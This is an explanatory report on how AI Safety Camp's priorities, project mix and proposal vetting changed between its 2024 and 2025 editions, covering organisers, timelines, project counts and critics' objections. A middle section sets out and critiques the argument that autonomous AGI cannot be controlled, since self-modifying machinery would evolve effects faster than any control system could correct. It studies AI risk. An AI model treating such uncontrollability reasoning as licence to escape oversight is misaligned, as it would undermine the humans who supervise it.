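# How AI Safety Camp's priorities and project selection changed between its ninth and tenth editions

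## What AI Safety Camp is and how its ninth and tenth editions were run

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme in which small teams spend about three months on a project that could reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. It began in April 2018 as a ten-day gathering in Gran Canaria and, by its own count, had hosted about 134 teams by the end of its tenth edition. The ninth edition (AISC9) ran from January to April 2024 and the tenth (AISC10) from January to April 2025. Months before each edition, the organisers published a call for research leads, who propose a project, choose a team for it and lead the work. Team members apply later to projects that the organisers have already accepted.

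The projects have little in common beyond their purpose. AI Safety Camp later reported that one AISC10 team tested whether language models could use experiments to work out the laws of small invented worlds, while another handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. When AI Safety Camp invited people to join AISC9 teams, project leads were looking for skills that included coding, economics, photography, marketing and law.

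Most participants have read about AI risk but not yet worked on it, according to Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, in comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising post from around the time of AISC9. Some come from introductory courses, and others are professionals with useful skills but little involvement in the field so far. They can take part from their own time zone, alongside a degree or a day job. AI Safety Camp told donors that it supports researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where much of the field works.

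Commenters under the fundraising post repeatedly compared the camp with MATS, a full-time, in-person programme that places selected researchers with well-known mentors. A participant from 2021–22 thought AISC's low commitment made it a good way to find out whether the field suits you, but said MATS had helped them more. Linsefors conceded that AISC participants are less talented on average. She prefers this because a lower bar admits people whom the prestigious programmes miss, and she cited the AISC participants who later get into MATS as proof. Those later admissions do show that the two programmes select differently. It is harder to tell how much the camp helped those people, and Linsefors was unsure how many of its most successful alumni would have succeeded anyway.

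Most of the research leads are not established mentors. Linsefors herself asked how the camp could go well if inexperienced people lead other inexperienced people. She answered that a research lead has an easier job than a mentor, because the lead has to suggest a project, write a plan for it and carry it out with the team, and any teaching is a bonus. The camp requires a written plan, helps with it where necessary, and expects leads to do a share of the work.

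There is some outside support for this. Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from earlier editions for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) and found that participants got surprisingly little from their mentors unless the mentor put in a lot of hours. Those camps had no research leads, so the interviews suggest only that teams can manage without close mentoring. A former participant whose own edition relied on established mentors took a look at the AISC9 projects, by their own account a very brief one, and thought them no worse on average.

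### The organisers

Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran AISC9 alone, as volunteers, because there was no money for salaries. Linsefors has a doctorate in physics, interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, and then joined Refine, a fellowship for conceptual alignment research. She helped organise the first camp, AISC8, AISC9 and AISC10. Ellen has co-organised every edition except the second, which he advised. He had earlier co-founded the Dutch effective altruism organisation, and he works on the limits of controlling AI and on campaigns to restrict its development. Of AISC9's two project areas, Ellen looked after the one for restricting AI development and Linsefors the one for everything else.

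Robert Kralisch joined them for AISC10. AI Safety Camp introduced him to donors as an independent alignment researcher who had worked on agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are), simulator theory (an account of language models as simulators rather than agents) and AI designs that would be easier to interpret. He also mentors junior researchers, and had led an AISC8 project on two frameworks for alignment research. According to AI Safety Camp's (2023) project reports, his colleagues had led AISC8 projects too. Linsefors led a literature review on the neurological basis of human values, and Ellen led an inquiry into whether anyone could control advanced AI at all.

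AISC10 was Linsefors's last camp as an organiser. She said she gets restless when she runs the same thing too many times and that she had other things to do. According to AI Safety Camp's next funding appeal, she would stay on as an adviser. Kralisch became coordinator for conceptual and technical research, and Ellen remained responsible for the projects on stopping or pausing AI. Both were still the camp's contacts when it raised money for a twelfth edition in 2026.

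### The steps of a round

Both rounds went through the same stages. After AISC9 ended, in April 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that AISC10 would have the same format and timeline, one year later. The round opened on 23 August 2024, when Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024) asked for proposals in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)*. The dates below come from the organisers' calls.

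| Step | AISC9 | AISC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leads' applications due | 6 October 2023 (late ones by 11 October) | 22 September 2024 |
| Refined proposals due | 3 November 2023 | 20 October 2024 |
| Accepted projects go online, team applications open | 10 November 2023 | 25 October 2024 |
| Team applications close | 1 December 2023 | 17 November 2024 |
| Leads finish choosing their teams | 22 December 2023 | 22 December 2024 |
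| Opening weekend | 13–14 January 2024 | 11–12 January 2025 |
| Project work | 15 January to 28 April 2024 | 13 January to 25 April 2025 |
| Final presentations | 25–28 April 2024 | 26–27 April 2025 (preliminary) |

People who want to lead a project fill in a template, using a separate document for each proposal. The idea need not be original, as long as they understand it and cite whoever had it first. They then get about a month of feedback, mostly as comments in the document. For both AISC9 and AISC10, AI Safety Camp promised everyone who applied on time at least one individual call, and said it would judge the refined proposal instead of the first draft.

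Once the accepted plans are online, anyone can read them and apply. For AISC9, the organisers advised applicants to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind, because the leads would read the applications themselves. The organisers would step in only if a project drew an overwhelming number of applications. Applicants to AISC10 could apply to as many projects as they wanted but join only one team. AI Safety Camp said it set this limit because people who had joined two teams in the past usually ran out of time and dropped one.

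The leads interview the candidates and make the final choice. This is the only stage that AISC10 made noticeably longer. Every step up to the close of team applications happened about two weeks earlier in the year than in AISC9, but the leads' deadline stayed at 22 December, so they had five weeks to pick a team instead of three.

After an opening weekend, the teams meet weekly and otherwise arrange their own hours. Each AISC9 team had a coordinator, who could also be the lead, to schedule meetings and check on tasks. The organisers are mostly uninvolved at this point, and in the AISC9 call they described themselves as "just there at the start". AISC10 leads could also apply for rooms at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which houses people from the effective altruism community, to meet their teams in person. The camp ends with team presentations, which AISC9 spread over four days. AISC10 may have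 finished early, since the organisers' record gives 20 April 2025 as its last day, a week before the planned presentations.

The stated minimum for part-time participation doubled between the two editions. AISC9 required at least five hours a week from everyone, or 75 hours over 15 weeks, though leads could favour applicants with more time. For AISC10, the organisers required at least ten hours a week from leads and told prospective team members that joining a team meant committing to ten or more. AI Safety Camp (2023) had asked AISC8 team members for ten hours a week, so AISC10 returned to an earlier requirement.

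### Why the lead brings the project

The early camps, by contrast, chose participants before topics. Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 hoping to find research collaborators, and left with a vague plan to rent a house and invite some. At the camp that grew out of this plan, the organisers interviewed applicants and accepted them on condition that they found a team. Participants then listed their preferred topics and, over a series of calls, were sorted into five teams around the most popular ones.

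In a report written soon afterwards, Linsefors and her co-author called team formation a complex problem. They had tried to settle the people, topics and teams all at once, rather than starting with one of them. This worked all right, but accepted applicants had to live with the uncertainty, and one team of five split in two because its topic was too small for five people. Finding outside advisers was also difficult. Busy senior researchers might not reply in time if the organisers waited until the teams had topics, but writing earlier would mean contacting people with the wrong specialism.

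Participants continued to come up with the projects through AISC5. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), Linsefors described this process as "kind of a mess" that sometimes grouped people who only superficially wanted the same thing. In AISC6, in 2022, mentors chose the research problems, but Ellen reported during the camp that at least half of the teams had ended up exploring angles their mentors hadn't planned for, and that the mentors who had given feedback were divided about the experience. AISC7 was a small, invitation-only camp near Prague.

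Since AISC8, in 2023, each project lead has brought their own project to the camp. Linsefors thinks this gives teams a clear direction from the start and members who want the same thing. The organisers also let leads choose their team members, apparently starting with AISC9. The AISC8 call mentions the organisers' decision on each applicant, while the AISC9 call describes direct review by the leads as a feature of "this round".

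This second step saved the organisers the most work. Reviewing team applications had been the most time-consuming part of running a camp, and reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, which a lead usually can. The camp went from 14 accepted projects in AISC8 to 29 in AISC9 while its staff shrank from three organisers to two, and Linsefors says the new format made this growth possible. The numbers fit her account, although the two organisers, both volunteers, also had less time for each project. In April 2024, Linsefors called feedback on proposals the camp's biggest bottleneck. That work grows with the number of people who want to lead projects, not the much larger number who want to join them.

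Most participants no longer help come up with the projects, which Linsefors considers a real loss but one worth accepting. Some leads have partly restored this role, against her explicit warnings, by leaving their project open and letting the team help decide what to do. She would like to see more of this in future camps, but only from leads who meet a higher standard, because she thinks it is harder to do well.

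### What the camp is for

Linsefors wrote her 2025 post because someone had pointed out during a fundraiser that the camp had never clearly explained its theory of change, or how it makes the world safer. She ranked the camp's purposes by importance and warned that this was her personal view and other organisers might disagree.

She puts learning by doing first, arguing that trying to achieve something in AI safety teaches things that reading can't, and that taking the first step is easier in company. An experienced mentor speeds this up but can't be essential, since the field would otherwise never have started. She puts networking second, and counts the founding of new teams as part of it. In the online format, participants are too busy to meet many people outside their own team, though over several months they do find out what their teammates are like to work with. Leads benefit most clearly,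 because they can recruit from a pool of applicants that no single project would have attracted. Most teams break up when the camp ends. Her favourite exception is AI Standards Lab, which continues an AISC8 project.

Direct outputs rank only third, since three months of part-time work isn't much and a new team spends some of it getting to know each other. Linsefors still insists that every project aim at real impact, partly because people learn more that way. Letting people test their fit for the field ranks fourth. She says she rarely thinks about it and included it because others often mention it, but she describes a participant who doubted being smart enough for safety research, joined AISC6 to give it one try, and is now a full-time researcher.

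In 2022, Ellen had given more weight to testing fit, which Linsefors puts near the bottom. Steiner had estimated that about 35% of the camp's value came from testing fit, 30% from signalling (giving future employers evidence of one's skill) and 15% from the research itself, and Ellen replied that this matched his impression of the first five editions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Linsefors later commented that Steiner's post fitted very well with her own view of the camp. Neither organiser put the research produced during those three months first.

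## Which projects the organisers asked for and accepted

When it called for AISC9 research leads, AI Safety Camp said the camp was about "ensuring future AI are safe". In the AISC10 call, it wanted future AIs to be "either reasonably safe or not built at all". Most of this later aim was already in the AISC9 call, where the organisers divided the camp's work into two areas. Under "To not build uncontrollable AI", they asked for work on restricting how far companies scale up AI. "Everything else" was open to any other idea, including ways to control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) or to give it human values. For AISC10, they moved the aim of not building some AI into the sentence about the whole camp.

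The organisers also dropped the premise on which they had based the first area in 2023, "reasons why 'AGI' cannot be controlled sufficiently (in time) to stay safe". Someone who only wanted to buy time for alignment research might have wondered whether they belonged there. The AISC10 call instead had a single open invitation for projects to stop or pause AI development, projects to align AI, "deconfusion research" (getting clearer about basic concepts) and anything else that might make the world safer from AI. In practice, Ellen had already been this broad. In January 2024, in comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he wrote that his area was for anyone who thought that safe control of AGI was not on track, that it had fundamental limits, or that companies were doing increasing harm by scaling up their uses of AI. He believed all three himself.

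The 2023 and 2024 invitations both listed stopping or pausing AI first, and AI Safety Camp also put the stop/pause projects at the top when it advertised the AISC9 teams. Linsefors later said on the AISC11 fundraising page that she had suggested listing them first on the website to give them "an extra signal boost". The order is therefore poor evidence that Ellen's priorities had taken over the camp.

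The AISC10 call gave some extra help to people interested in Ellen's area, stopping harmful AI. They could email him or follow a link to his project ideas, which he had posted the day before. The call included a similar link for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), but the organisers had no particular recommendations for other topics.

Ellen's list is partly a manifesto. He wrote that companies scale their models recklessly and use safety researchers to give the public an impression of safety. He hoped to ally with others who have reasons to restrict AI, such as artists, privacy advocates, workers and people who live near data centres. He was looking for four kinds of project:

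- research into a neglected reason for restricting AI
- engineering that demonstrates how existing models are unsafe, or defines what a safe model would be designed to do
- outreach to specific groups that are worried about AI
- direct action that exposes mass violations of a civil right and offers legal means to restrict the companies

For three of the four, he gave an AISC9 project as his example, so he seems to have been asking for more projects like the ones he already had.

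### What the organisers believe about AI risk

Ellen thinks that nobody could control fully autonomous AI well enough to keep it safe for humans. The argument comes from Forrest Landry, whose work on it has been supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker for work on AI risk. He argues that machinery that runs without human workers and modifies and reproduces its own parts would evolve. Parts that happen to have effects that help them persist or spread would become more common, whatever the designers intended. Ellen expects this process to eventually change the environment in ways that suit the machinery and kill us.

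To prevent that, the system would have to notice and correct the dangerous effects before they built up, which Ellen argues it couldn't do fast enough. More intelligence requires more components to process information, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Going from ten components to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. He concludes that evolution can always select from a larger set of effects than the system can detect, model, evaluate and correct, and that the gap widens as the system grows.

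Landry's toy model of this gap is called "hashiness", after cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that the only practical way to learn the output is to run the function. The more an AI's behaviour resembles a hash, the less of it anyone can predict. Ellen says the model also needs an assumption about how easily a control system could aim for the conditions that humans need to live. He hopes to show that AGI would be uncontainable even on conservative assumptions about both.

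Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher and later a donor to the camp, discussed the argument with Ellen and Landry when he took part in AISC6. According to Ellen, Bushnaq held that a superintelligent system would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could select for. Ellen replied that this opinion is common but unsound, because of the widening gap. Bushnaq later wrote that he had found Landry's arguments unconvincing, hadn't managed to get across why, and had stopped trying because it was draining. Ellen objected that Bushnaq had stated a conviction without saying where the reasoning failed.

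Even if Ellen is right about the gap, a control system can ignore most effects if it catches the ones that matter, just as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking the air molecules. Ellen seems to allow for this, since at one point he narrows the claim to effects that could build up to something lethal. But then he needs to show that the system would miss some of the lethal effects, and counting interactions can't show that. The assumption about human living conditions might show it, if someone developed the argument.

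Remmelt Ellen led an AISC10 project whose goal, according to his proposal *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (Ellen, 2024), was to make the model's reasoning straightforward to verify. Anders Sandberg, who had written with Landry before, was already putting the model into mathematical notation, and the team would either construct a proof or help him check one. A commenter on the proposal guessed that the team would end up with something like Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can decide how every possible program will behave. Such a result would leave open whether engineers could control a particular program. In AI Safety Camp's summary after the camp, the team described a "first, exploratory step" and was still asking whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or in sudden jumps, a question on which Ellen's argument depends.

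Linsefors disagrees with him about alignment. She thinks it is probably possible, though she isn't sure, and that researchers need more time to solve it. She is therefore glad to have projects that slow AI down, as long as the side effects aren't too bad. By the AISC11 fundraiser she was arguing more strongly that development "needs to slow down" because alignment did not look on track. She also said that much of the AI safety community was far too friendly with the leading AI companies. She still wanted technical work to continue.

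Her choice of projects follows from her uncertainty. She has tried many approaches to AI safety, started more projects than she finished, and changed her mind often enough to distrust any single perspective. She also sees a significant chance that nobody has thought of the solution to alignment yet, and believes that people find such things by following their own ideas, without curation from above. She calls this a "lets try everything" approach. It leaves the mix of projects largely to the applicants, so a change in the mix can reflect them as much as the organisers.

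Kralisch's position is less clear. His earlier work, which included simulator theory and agent foundations, puts him with Linsefors on the technical side. Ellen told a donor that Kralisch would have different thoughts about the projects he supports. AISC10 included a project to write an introduction to simulator theory and its implications for alignment, a topic with no project of its own in AISC9, but the number of agent foundations projects fell in his first year as an organiser.

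Since each organiser could accept projects alone, they didn't have to settle any of this.

### The two lists compared

AI Safety Camp advertised 29 projects for AISC9 and 32 for AISC10. The organisers changed several of the headings between the two editions, so a dash in the table means only that the heading did not exist that year.

| Category | What the projects are about | AISC9 | AISC10 |
|---|---|---|---|
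| Stop/pause | Halting, slowing or restricting AI development | 4 | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 6 | 4 |
| Evaluating and steering models (AISC9); evaluating risks from AI (AISC10) | Testing what models can do or tend to do; in AISC9 also adjusting their behaviour, in AISC10 also theories of risk | 6 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 4 | 3 |
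| Miscellaneous alignment methods | Various ways to make AI do what people want | 6 | – |
| Train aligned/helper AIs | Building AI with good values, or AI that helps with research and decisions | – | 5 |
| Prevent jailbreaks/misuse | Making it harder to get harmful behaviour out of a model | – | 3 |
| Other | Whatever fits nowhere else | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **29** | **32** |

Two of the AISC10 headings are new, but the work under them is less so. Six people led projects in both editions, some under a different heading the second time. Domenic Rosati's AISC9 project, under miscellaneous alignment methods, looked for ways to edit and steer a model that would withstand attempts to make it harmful. In AISC10 he extended a technique from an earlier camp to models that learn from rewards, and the organisers listed this under preventing misuse. Nell Watson moved from miscellaneous methods to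 training aligned AIs, with two projects on fitting AI to people's values. A researcher known as Sahil moved from agent foundations to training aligned AIs, with a project on AI interfaces for research. Alice Rigg and Johannes Mayer stayed in interpretability and agent foundations, respectively.

The "Other" category doubled to six projects in AISC10. In AISC9 it held a study of economic safety nets, a cryptographic scheme for restricting access to powerful models, and a plan to run an online conference. Five of the six AISC10 projects were technical alignment research that the AISC9 organisers would probably have called miscellaneous methods. One of these tested "soft optimisation", which limits how hard an AI pursues its goal, in case the goal is slightly wrong. The AISC9 organisers had put a project on much the same idea, agents that satisfy a target range instead of maximising a score,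 under miscellaneous methods. The sixth AISC10 project was a legal one on giving AI systems rights in order to make humans safer.

Apart from the relabelling, the clearest difference is that interpretability and agent foundations shrank from ten projects to seven while the whole list grew. This change is small and may be chance. The AISC10 call linked to ideas in two areas. One grew by a single project and the other, interpretability, lost two, which suggests that the links had little effect on what people proposed.

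### How much of the camp was about stopping AI

Stop/pause projects made up 4 of 29 projects in AISC9 (14%) and 5 of 32 in AISC10 (16%). Counting one project more or less would change either share by about three percentage points, so the comparison is sensitive to which projects are classed as stop/pause.

Two of the five stop/pause projects in AISC10 had no lead when AI Safety Camp advertised them, and each came with a note that it needed one to go ahead. Without these two, the stop/pause share falls to 10%. Both eventually found people and appear in AI Safety Camp's record of AISC10, which lists 27 projects, four of them under stop/pause. The fifth, a project on lobbying and communication for the campaign group PauseAI, is missing from the record. It may have folded, or it may have had nothing to publish.

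AISC9 also lost projects along the way. The organisers counted 26 under way in January 2024, when Ellen was still discussing all four of his, and AI Safety Camp mentioned a few cancellations by the end. Four of 26 and four of 27 are both about 15%. The two totals come from different points in the camp, but they don't suggest that the share grew.

Counting projects by subject gives more support to the idea that the camp shifted. The organisers filed Ellen's hashiness project under evaluating risks, although his list of ideas for stopping AI includes it as an example of the research he wanted. If it is counted as a stop/pause project, AISC10 had six on its published list, or 19%. AISC9 had nothing similar outside Ellen's area, so its share stays at 14%, and the difference is only two projects.

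When AI Safety Camp raised money for AISC10, it told donors that with funding it could go from 4 projects restricting corporate AI development to 15. Lack of money might explain part of the shortfall, but I doubt it explains most of it. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the campaign raised just enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more camp.

 

Linsefors says that projects don't compete for places, because the organisers accept everything that meets a minimum standard. Unless Ellen turned many proposals away, he had room for more than he received. The two projects without leads also suggest that the camp had ideas for stopping AI but too few people to run them.

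### From copyright law to protest movements

The stop/pause projects changed more in kind than in number. In AISC9, Igor Krawczuk's team wanted to borrow the "operational design domain" from engineering, where it specifies the conditions a product is built for. Developers usually try to forbid a language model's bad behaviours one at a time, but Krawczuk proposed to define what a product is for and allow nothing else. Ellen himself led a project to find lawyers for artists and writers whose work AI companies had used as training data. He reasoned that court orders against using copyrighted data would pause the training of large models. Tristan Williams's team studied whether mass messages from voters influence the US Congress, and which messages about AI would work best. The fourth project was a news website about the misuse of generative AI.

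Peter Barnett, a 2021 camp participant, expressed unease about this area in comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He said that three of the four projects were about communication, politics or advocacy, and that they could make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless" if they went badly. He would have been more comfortable with projects that tried to understand a tactic before using it. Ellen replied that each project was carefully scoped. The lawyers would rely on existing law, and Williams's team would assess messaging campaigns without running one (though an earlier summary of the plan had left room for running one if time allowed). Ellen had still considered Williams's project "on the edge", and approved it on condition that Williams recruited people with expertise in policy communication.

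A year later, Ellen's area included projects that went well past that edge. One was a video campaign for Stop AI, an activist group that demands a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. The plan was to show short adverts to a million people a week, some featuring experts and famous people and others featuring teachers, nurses and construction workers. Each advert would link to a regular call where viewers could sign up to protest, donate or record their own advert. Chris Gerrby's team set out to write a growth strategy for PauseAI, which wants a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems. They would study how other movements had grown quickly and recommend ways to gain more volunteers, donors and protesters within 6 to 12 months. The lobbying project was also for PauseAI.

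Three of the five projects directly served a campaign organisation, while none of the four AISC9 projects had done so for PauseAI or Stop AI. Ellen's list of ideas doesn't explain this. He had asked for outreach to specific groups, and his examples were studies, engineering and legal work. The lobbying and growth projects still included a good deal of research, which is roughly what Barnett had wanted, but the Stop AI videos were advocacy from the start.

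Legal and policy work also continued. Marcel Mir Teijeiro, who had worked on copyright and training-data transparency in AISC9, led a project to build a course on how companies and governments could use AI to exploit gaps in the law. Another team planned a white paper on a global pause for training runs larger than GPT-4's, enforced at choke points in the AI chip supply chain.

Ellen told donors that he might get more stop/pause projects in 2026, and that this excited him most as an organiser. AI Safety Camp advertised 27 projects for AISC11. Judging by their summaries, five (19%) were clearly about stopping AI or campaigning against it: a YouTube channel on losing control of AI, a writers' circle for critiques of AI companies, outreach to groups that oppose AI's harms, a model of the routes to an international treaty on pausing AI, and local organising for Stop AI. AISC10 also had five such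 projects, but on a longer list.

Three more AISC11 projects were borderline. They dealt with the psychological harms of chatbots, consumer pressure on AI companies, and public campaigns over how AI is used. Counting them raises the share to 30%, about twice that of either earlier edition. Two of the three had leads who had been team members on AISC10 stop/pause projects, Manuela García Toro on the PauseAI growth strategy and Ananthi Al Ramiah on the chip white paper. The camp may have started to train the leads it had been short of, although both chose to work on the harms and uses of AI rather than on a pause.

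## How project leads and proposals were vetted

AISC9 project leads needed some previous research experience. A year of a PhD, an AI safety research programme (including an earlier AISC) or a research internship at an AI safety organisation was enough, and other research experience could count too. The organisers kept this requirement almost word for word a year later, but changed some of the other conditions.

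| | AISC9 | AISC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Research experience | Some required | Some required |
| Lead's minimum hours per week | 5, like every team member | 10 |
| Proposals per person | No limit | No limit |
| Projects per lead | Two at most, one recommended | One |
| Main reviewer | Ellen for projects on restricting AI, Linsefors for everything else | The organiser whose ideas match the proposal best |
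| Other reviewers | Former leads and up to a handful of trusted people | Former leads and up to a handful of trusted people |

AI Safety Camp asked leads for five hours a week per project in AISC9 and ten hours a week for one project in AISC10. The increase strengthened a part of the format that Linsefors already relied on. In January 2024, she had said in comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that leads who take an active part in the work largely make up for being less experienced than those in other programmes.

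The new way of assigning reviewers probably made less difference than it seems to. Ellen was still responsible for the stop/pause projects, so the main effect was that Linsefors could split reviewing the technical proposals with Kralisch.

### The four criteria

In both rounds the organisers said they would judge four things:

1. Theory of change: if the project succeeds, how does this make the world safer?
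2. Plan and fit: is the plan well thought out, and could a remote team carry it out in three months?
3. Downside risk: what harm could the project do, and how does the lead plan to prevent it?
4. The lead: does this person have the skills, commitment and time to follow through?

The last three questions are the same in both calls. In the AISC9 call, the first was headed "Theory of impact", and the organisers asked how the project would help reduce "large-scale risks of AI development and deployment". For AISC10, they changed the heading and asked about the project's relevance for "AI Safety", but kept the words "theory of impact" in the question itself. The new wording is slightly broader, but it looks more like an edit than a change of policy.

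Only the third criterion came with a fixed reason for rejection. The organisers would not accept a project they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety. They called this the most common risk for AI safety projects, but it applies mainly to technical work. A campaign against AI companies is unlikely to make AI more capable, though it could misinform people or put them off. The organisers left it to the leads to identify risks of that kind.

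For AISC10, AI Safety Camp gave project leads a template with more detailed questions. It suggested that they explain their assumptions about AGI or human society, their first step, and what they would do if the plan went wrong. They could also describe the most and least ambitious versions of the project. A separate section covered downside risks, meaning ways the project could make the world worse, and the template reminded leads to put ordinary reasons for failure in the plan instead. The organisers linked to four accepted AISC9 projects as examples, including Ellen's project with lawyers, so they apparently welcomed similar proposals.

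For AISC10, AI Safety Camp advertised two stop/pause projects that still needed a lead. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion, because the organisers had no lead whose skills and commitment they could assess.

### What it took to be accepted

The organisers judged the refined proposal, so the month of feedback was part of the vetting. A lead with a weak first draft could still get in by responding well to comments, and the organisers could use the individual call to find out how much thought was behind the document. Linsefors used these calls to ask about theory of change, which she called the only thing she filtered hard for in her area of AISC9. She wanted every lead to have thought about AI risk and why their plan could make a difference.

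Otherwise her threshold was low. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a downside risk that was not too large, and a theory of change that worked "under some reasonable and self consistent assumptions". The organiser doesn't have to share those assumptions, so this test can admit both a project to stop AI on the grounds that alignment is impossible and a project to solve alignment. In its appeal for AISC11, AI Safety Camp described a similar policy. The organisers might accept a proposal they did not yet consider a priority, provided that the lead used their feedback and put time into guiding the team.

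Tristan Williams led the AISC9 project on messages to Congress. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for AISC11, he wrote that he probably wasn't experienced enough to have led a project in SPAR, another part-time research programme. He thought AISC had given him a chance because the organisers judged him largely on his idea.

A proposal also needed only one organiser's approval. In AISC9, Linsefors and Ellen could each accept projects into their own area without asking the other. Linsefors explained in January 2025 that any of the three AISC10 organisers could accept any project they liked, and that all three would then support it. They agreed to this because they thought the diversity was worth it, even if each disliked some of the others' choices.

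Letting one person accept a project alone suits a camp that wants to try everything, but it fits less well with Linsefors's statement that month that the organisers were strictest about harm. The decision may fall to whoever is least worried about a project's side effects, whereas a group that puts avoiding harm first would normally give each member a veto. This may not have mattered much in practice. Linsefors said that Ellen had so far not accepted any project that Linsefors herself would have rejected.

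### How many proposals they rejected

When they raised money for AISC10, Linsefors and Ellen disclosed that they had rejected a third of the AISC9 proposals in Ellen's area and a fifth of the rest. The camp advertised four projects in his area and 25 in hers, so he rejected about two of roughly six proposals and she rejected about six of roughly 31. If Ellen had rejected a fifth of his proposals, he would have accepted less than one more project. The numbers are too small to show that he was stricter than Linsefors, but there is no evidence in them that he was more lenient.

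The two organisers themselves listed "not being selective enough of projects" among the likely ways for the camp to fail. They wanted more time to evaluate plans and to ask potential leads about their cruxes, the beliefs on which a plan depends. As volunteers, they wrote, they had to "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough. The bar in AISC9 was therefore low partly because they had too little time. Linsefors said that with more staff she would help the leads improve their projects, so she did not necessarily want to reject more people.

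AI Safety Camp doesn't seem to have published a rejection rate for AISC10 proposals. It reported 405 applications for 32 projects, and Linsefors wrote in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that 192 of 420 applicants got in. Both figures cover people applying to join a team, and project leads chose among them. Without a rejection rate for proposals, it is impossible to say whether a third organiser made vetting stricter.

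### Whether the bar was too low

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker for work on AI risk. He looked at the leads and their teams directly and was unexcited by almost all of them. He also thought the leads were much worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant.

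Habryka was writing about the 2023 camp, AISC8, so his assessment doesn't cover the leads of AISC9 or AISC10. He gave more weight to the quality of the leads because the camp was now built around them, and he thought this made the success of earlier camps a poorer guide. AISC9 and AISC10 kept this format, so a donor would have had the same reason to look closely at their project leads.

Linsefors answered in January 2025 that this was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited about most of the field's work. She wasn't sure why Habryka had only recently begun to see the camp's breadth as a problem. She suggested that the new structure had made him pay more attention to the projects, or that this camp happened to have fewer he liked, and she acknowledged that the new format might produce less exciting projects by his standards. She thought the camp's openness led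 to both the few projects he liked and the many he didn't, and she expected other people to favor different ones.

That last claim is important for her case because if good judges disagree about which projects are worthwhile, a stricter organiser would reject some of the best ones along with the worst. The camp could raise its average quality by listening to those judges if they mostly agree. Nobody in the discussion had asked several experts to rate the same list of proposals, which would have helped to show how much they agree.

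In January 2024, AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining to support the camp in its current form. MATS had been getting better and more prestigious, so he expected AISC not to attract the best people. He also thought a few researchers produce most of the value in the field, which would make the number of newcomers a poor measure of success.

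Linsefors replied that MATS has to make the most of its few mentors' time, while anyone can apply to lead an AISC project, including people "you've never heard of". She said that someone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that these programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She wasn't sure the first belief was wrong, but she found the second absurd.

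She is right that no selection process is perfect, but the people MATS misses could still be too few, or too hard to find among the rest, to justify the cost of a second programme. The camp's low cost is a better argument for it. Peter Barnett, the former participant who was uneasy about the advocacy projects, reasoned that even someone who was 80% confident that only top talent matters should probably want AISC to exist, because it was so cheap. Lucius Bushnaq, who had donated €5,000 to the camp, thought MATS and similar programmes were far too small to serve everyone, and that the research lead format had some chance of working at a much larger scale. Kwa later wrote that he might accept Linsefors's explanation of why lower average talent was all right.

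Kwa also thought that a post on soft optimisation by an earlier AISC team was slightly below one of his own in quality and volume, although he estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on it and he had spent nine. A member of the team put its time at 12 to 15 person-weeks and said that they were beginners who had spent much of it learning the topic. Even on the lower estimate they were slower than Kwa, but beginners usually would be, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the organisers should have rejected the project.

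### What newcomers can judge for themselves

If the organisers accept everything that seems worth a try, some participants will spend three months on a bad project. Linsefors answered that participants are adults, so the organisers require each plan to contain enough information for people to decide whether to join, and leave the decision to them. She took seriously that one participant in the previous camp regretted joining and felt they could have learned more by doing other things. But she thought many people would still learn more from a mediocre project than on their own, since far more people want to work on AI safety than there are places for.

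Chris Leong, who led an AISC10 project on wise AI advisers, thought this expected too much of people who are new to the field. He had just donated to the camp and was grateful for it, but he wanted the organisers to filter projects "a bit more" and to insist on a strong theory of impact for each one, partly so that participants would learn how to think about impact themselves. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required a theory of impact that made sense, and that this was one of their main criteria.

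Her reply only partly answers his point. A theory can make sense, given its assumptions, without being strong, and beginners are least able to check the assumptions. Barnett had raised a similar concern a year earlier, that newcomers who joined Ellen's area might not know how unusual its views were among AI safety researchers. The AISC10 template helped a little by inviting leads to state their assumptions, but it didn't require them to say how many researchers would disagree.

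The organisers later moved towards Leong's position. In its appeal for AISC12 in 2026, AI Safety Camp said it intended to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during applications, so that participants would develop better research intuitions.

### The dispute over Ellen's judgement

Kwa had also doubted whether Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen kept sharing Landry's writing on why AGI would be uncontrollable. The question came up again on LessWrong in January 2025, after Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025) appealed for money for AISC11. Habryka wrote that Ellen was the main reason he didn't support the camp. He considered stopping AI a reasonable aim, but objected to the quality of Ellen's arguments and the confidence with which Ellen made them.

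Habryka said that many people near the camp thought it had got worse, and that its record over the last few editions was negative, though he wasn't very confident about this. He also said he had come across at least three or four conversations in which people who were considering the camp, or talking about others who were, had substantial hesitations because of Ellen. He would advise people against taking part.

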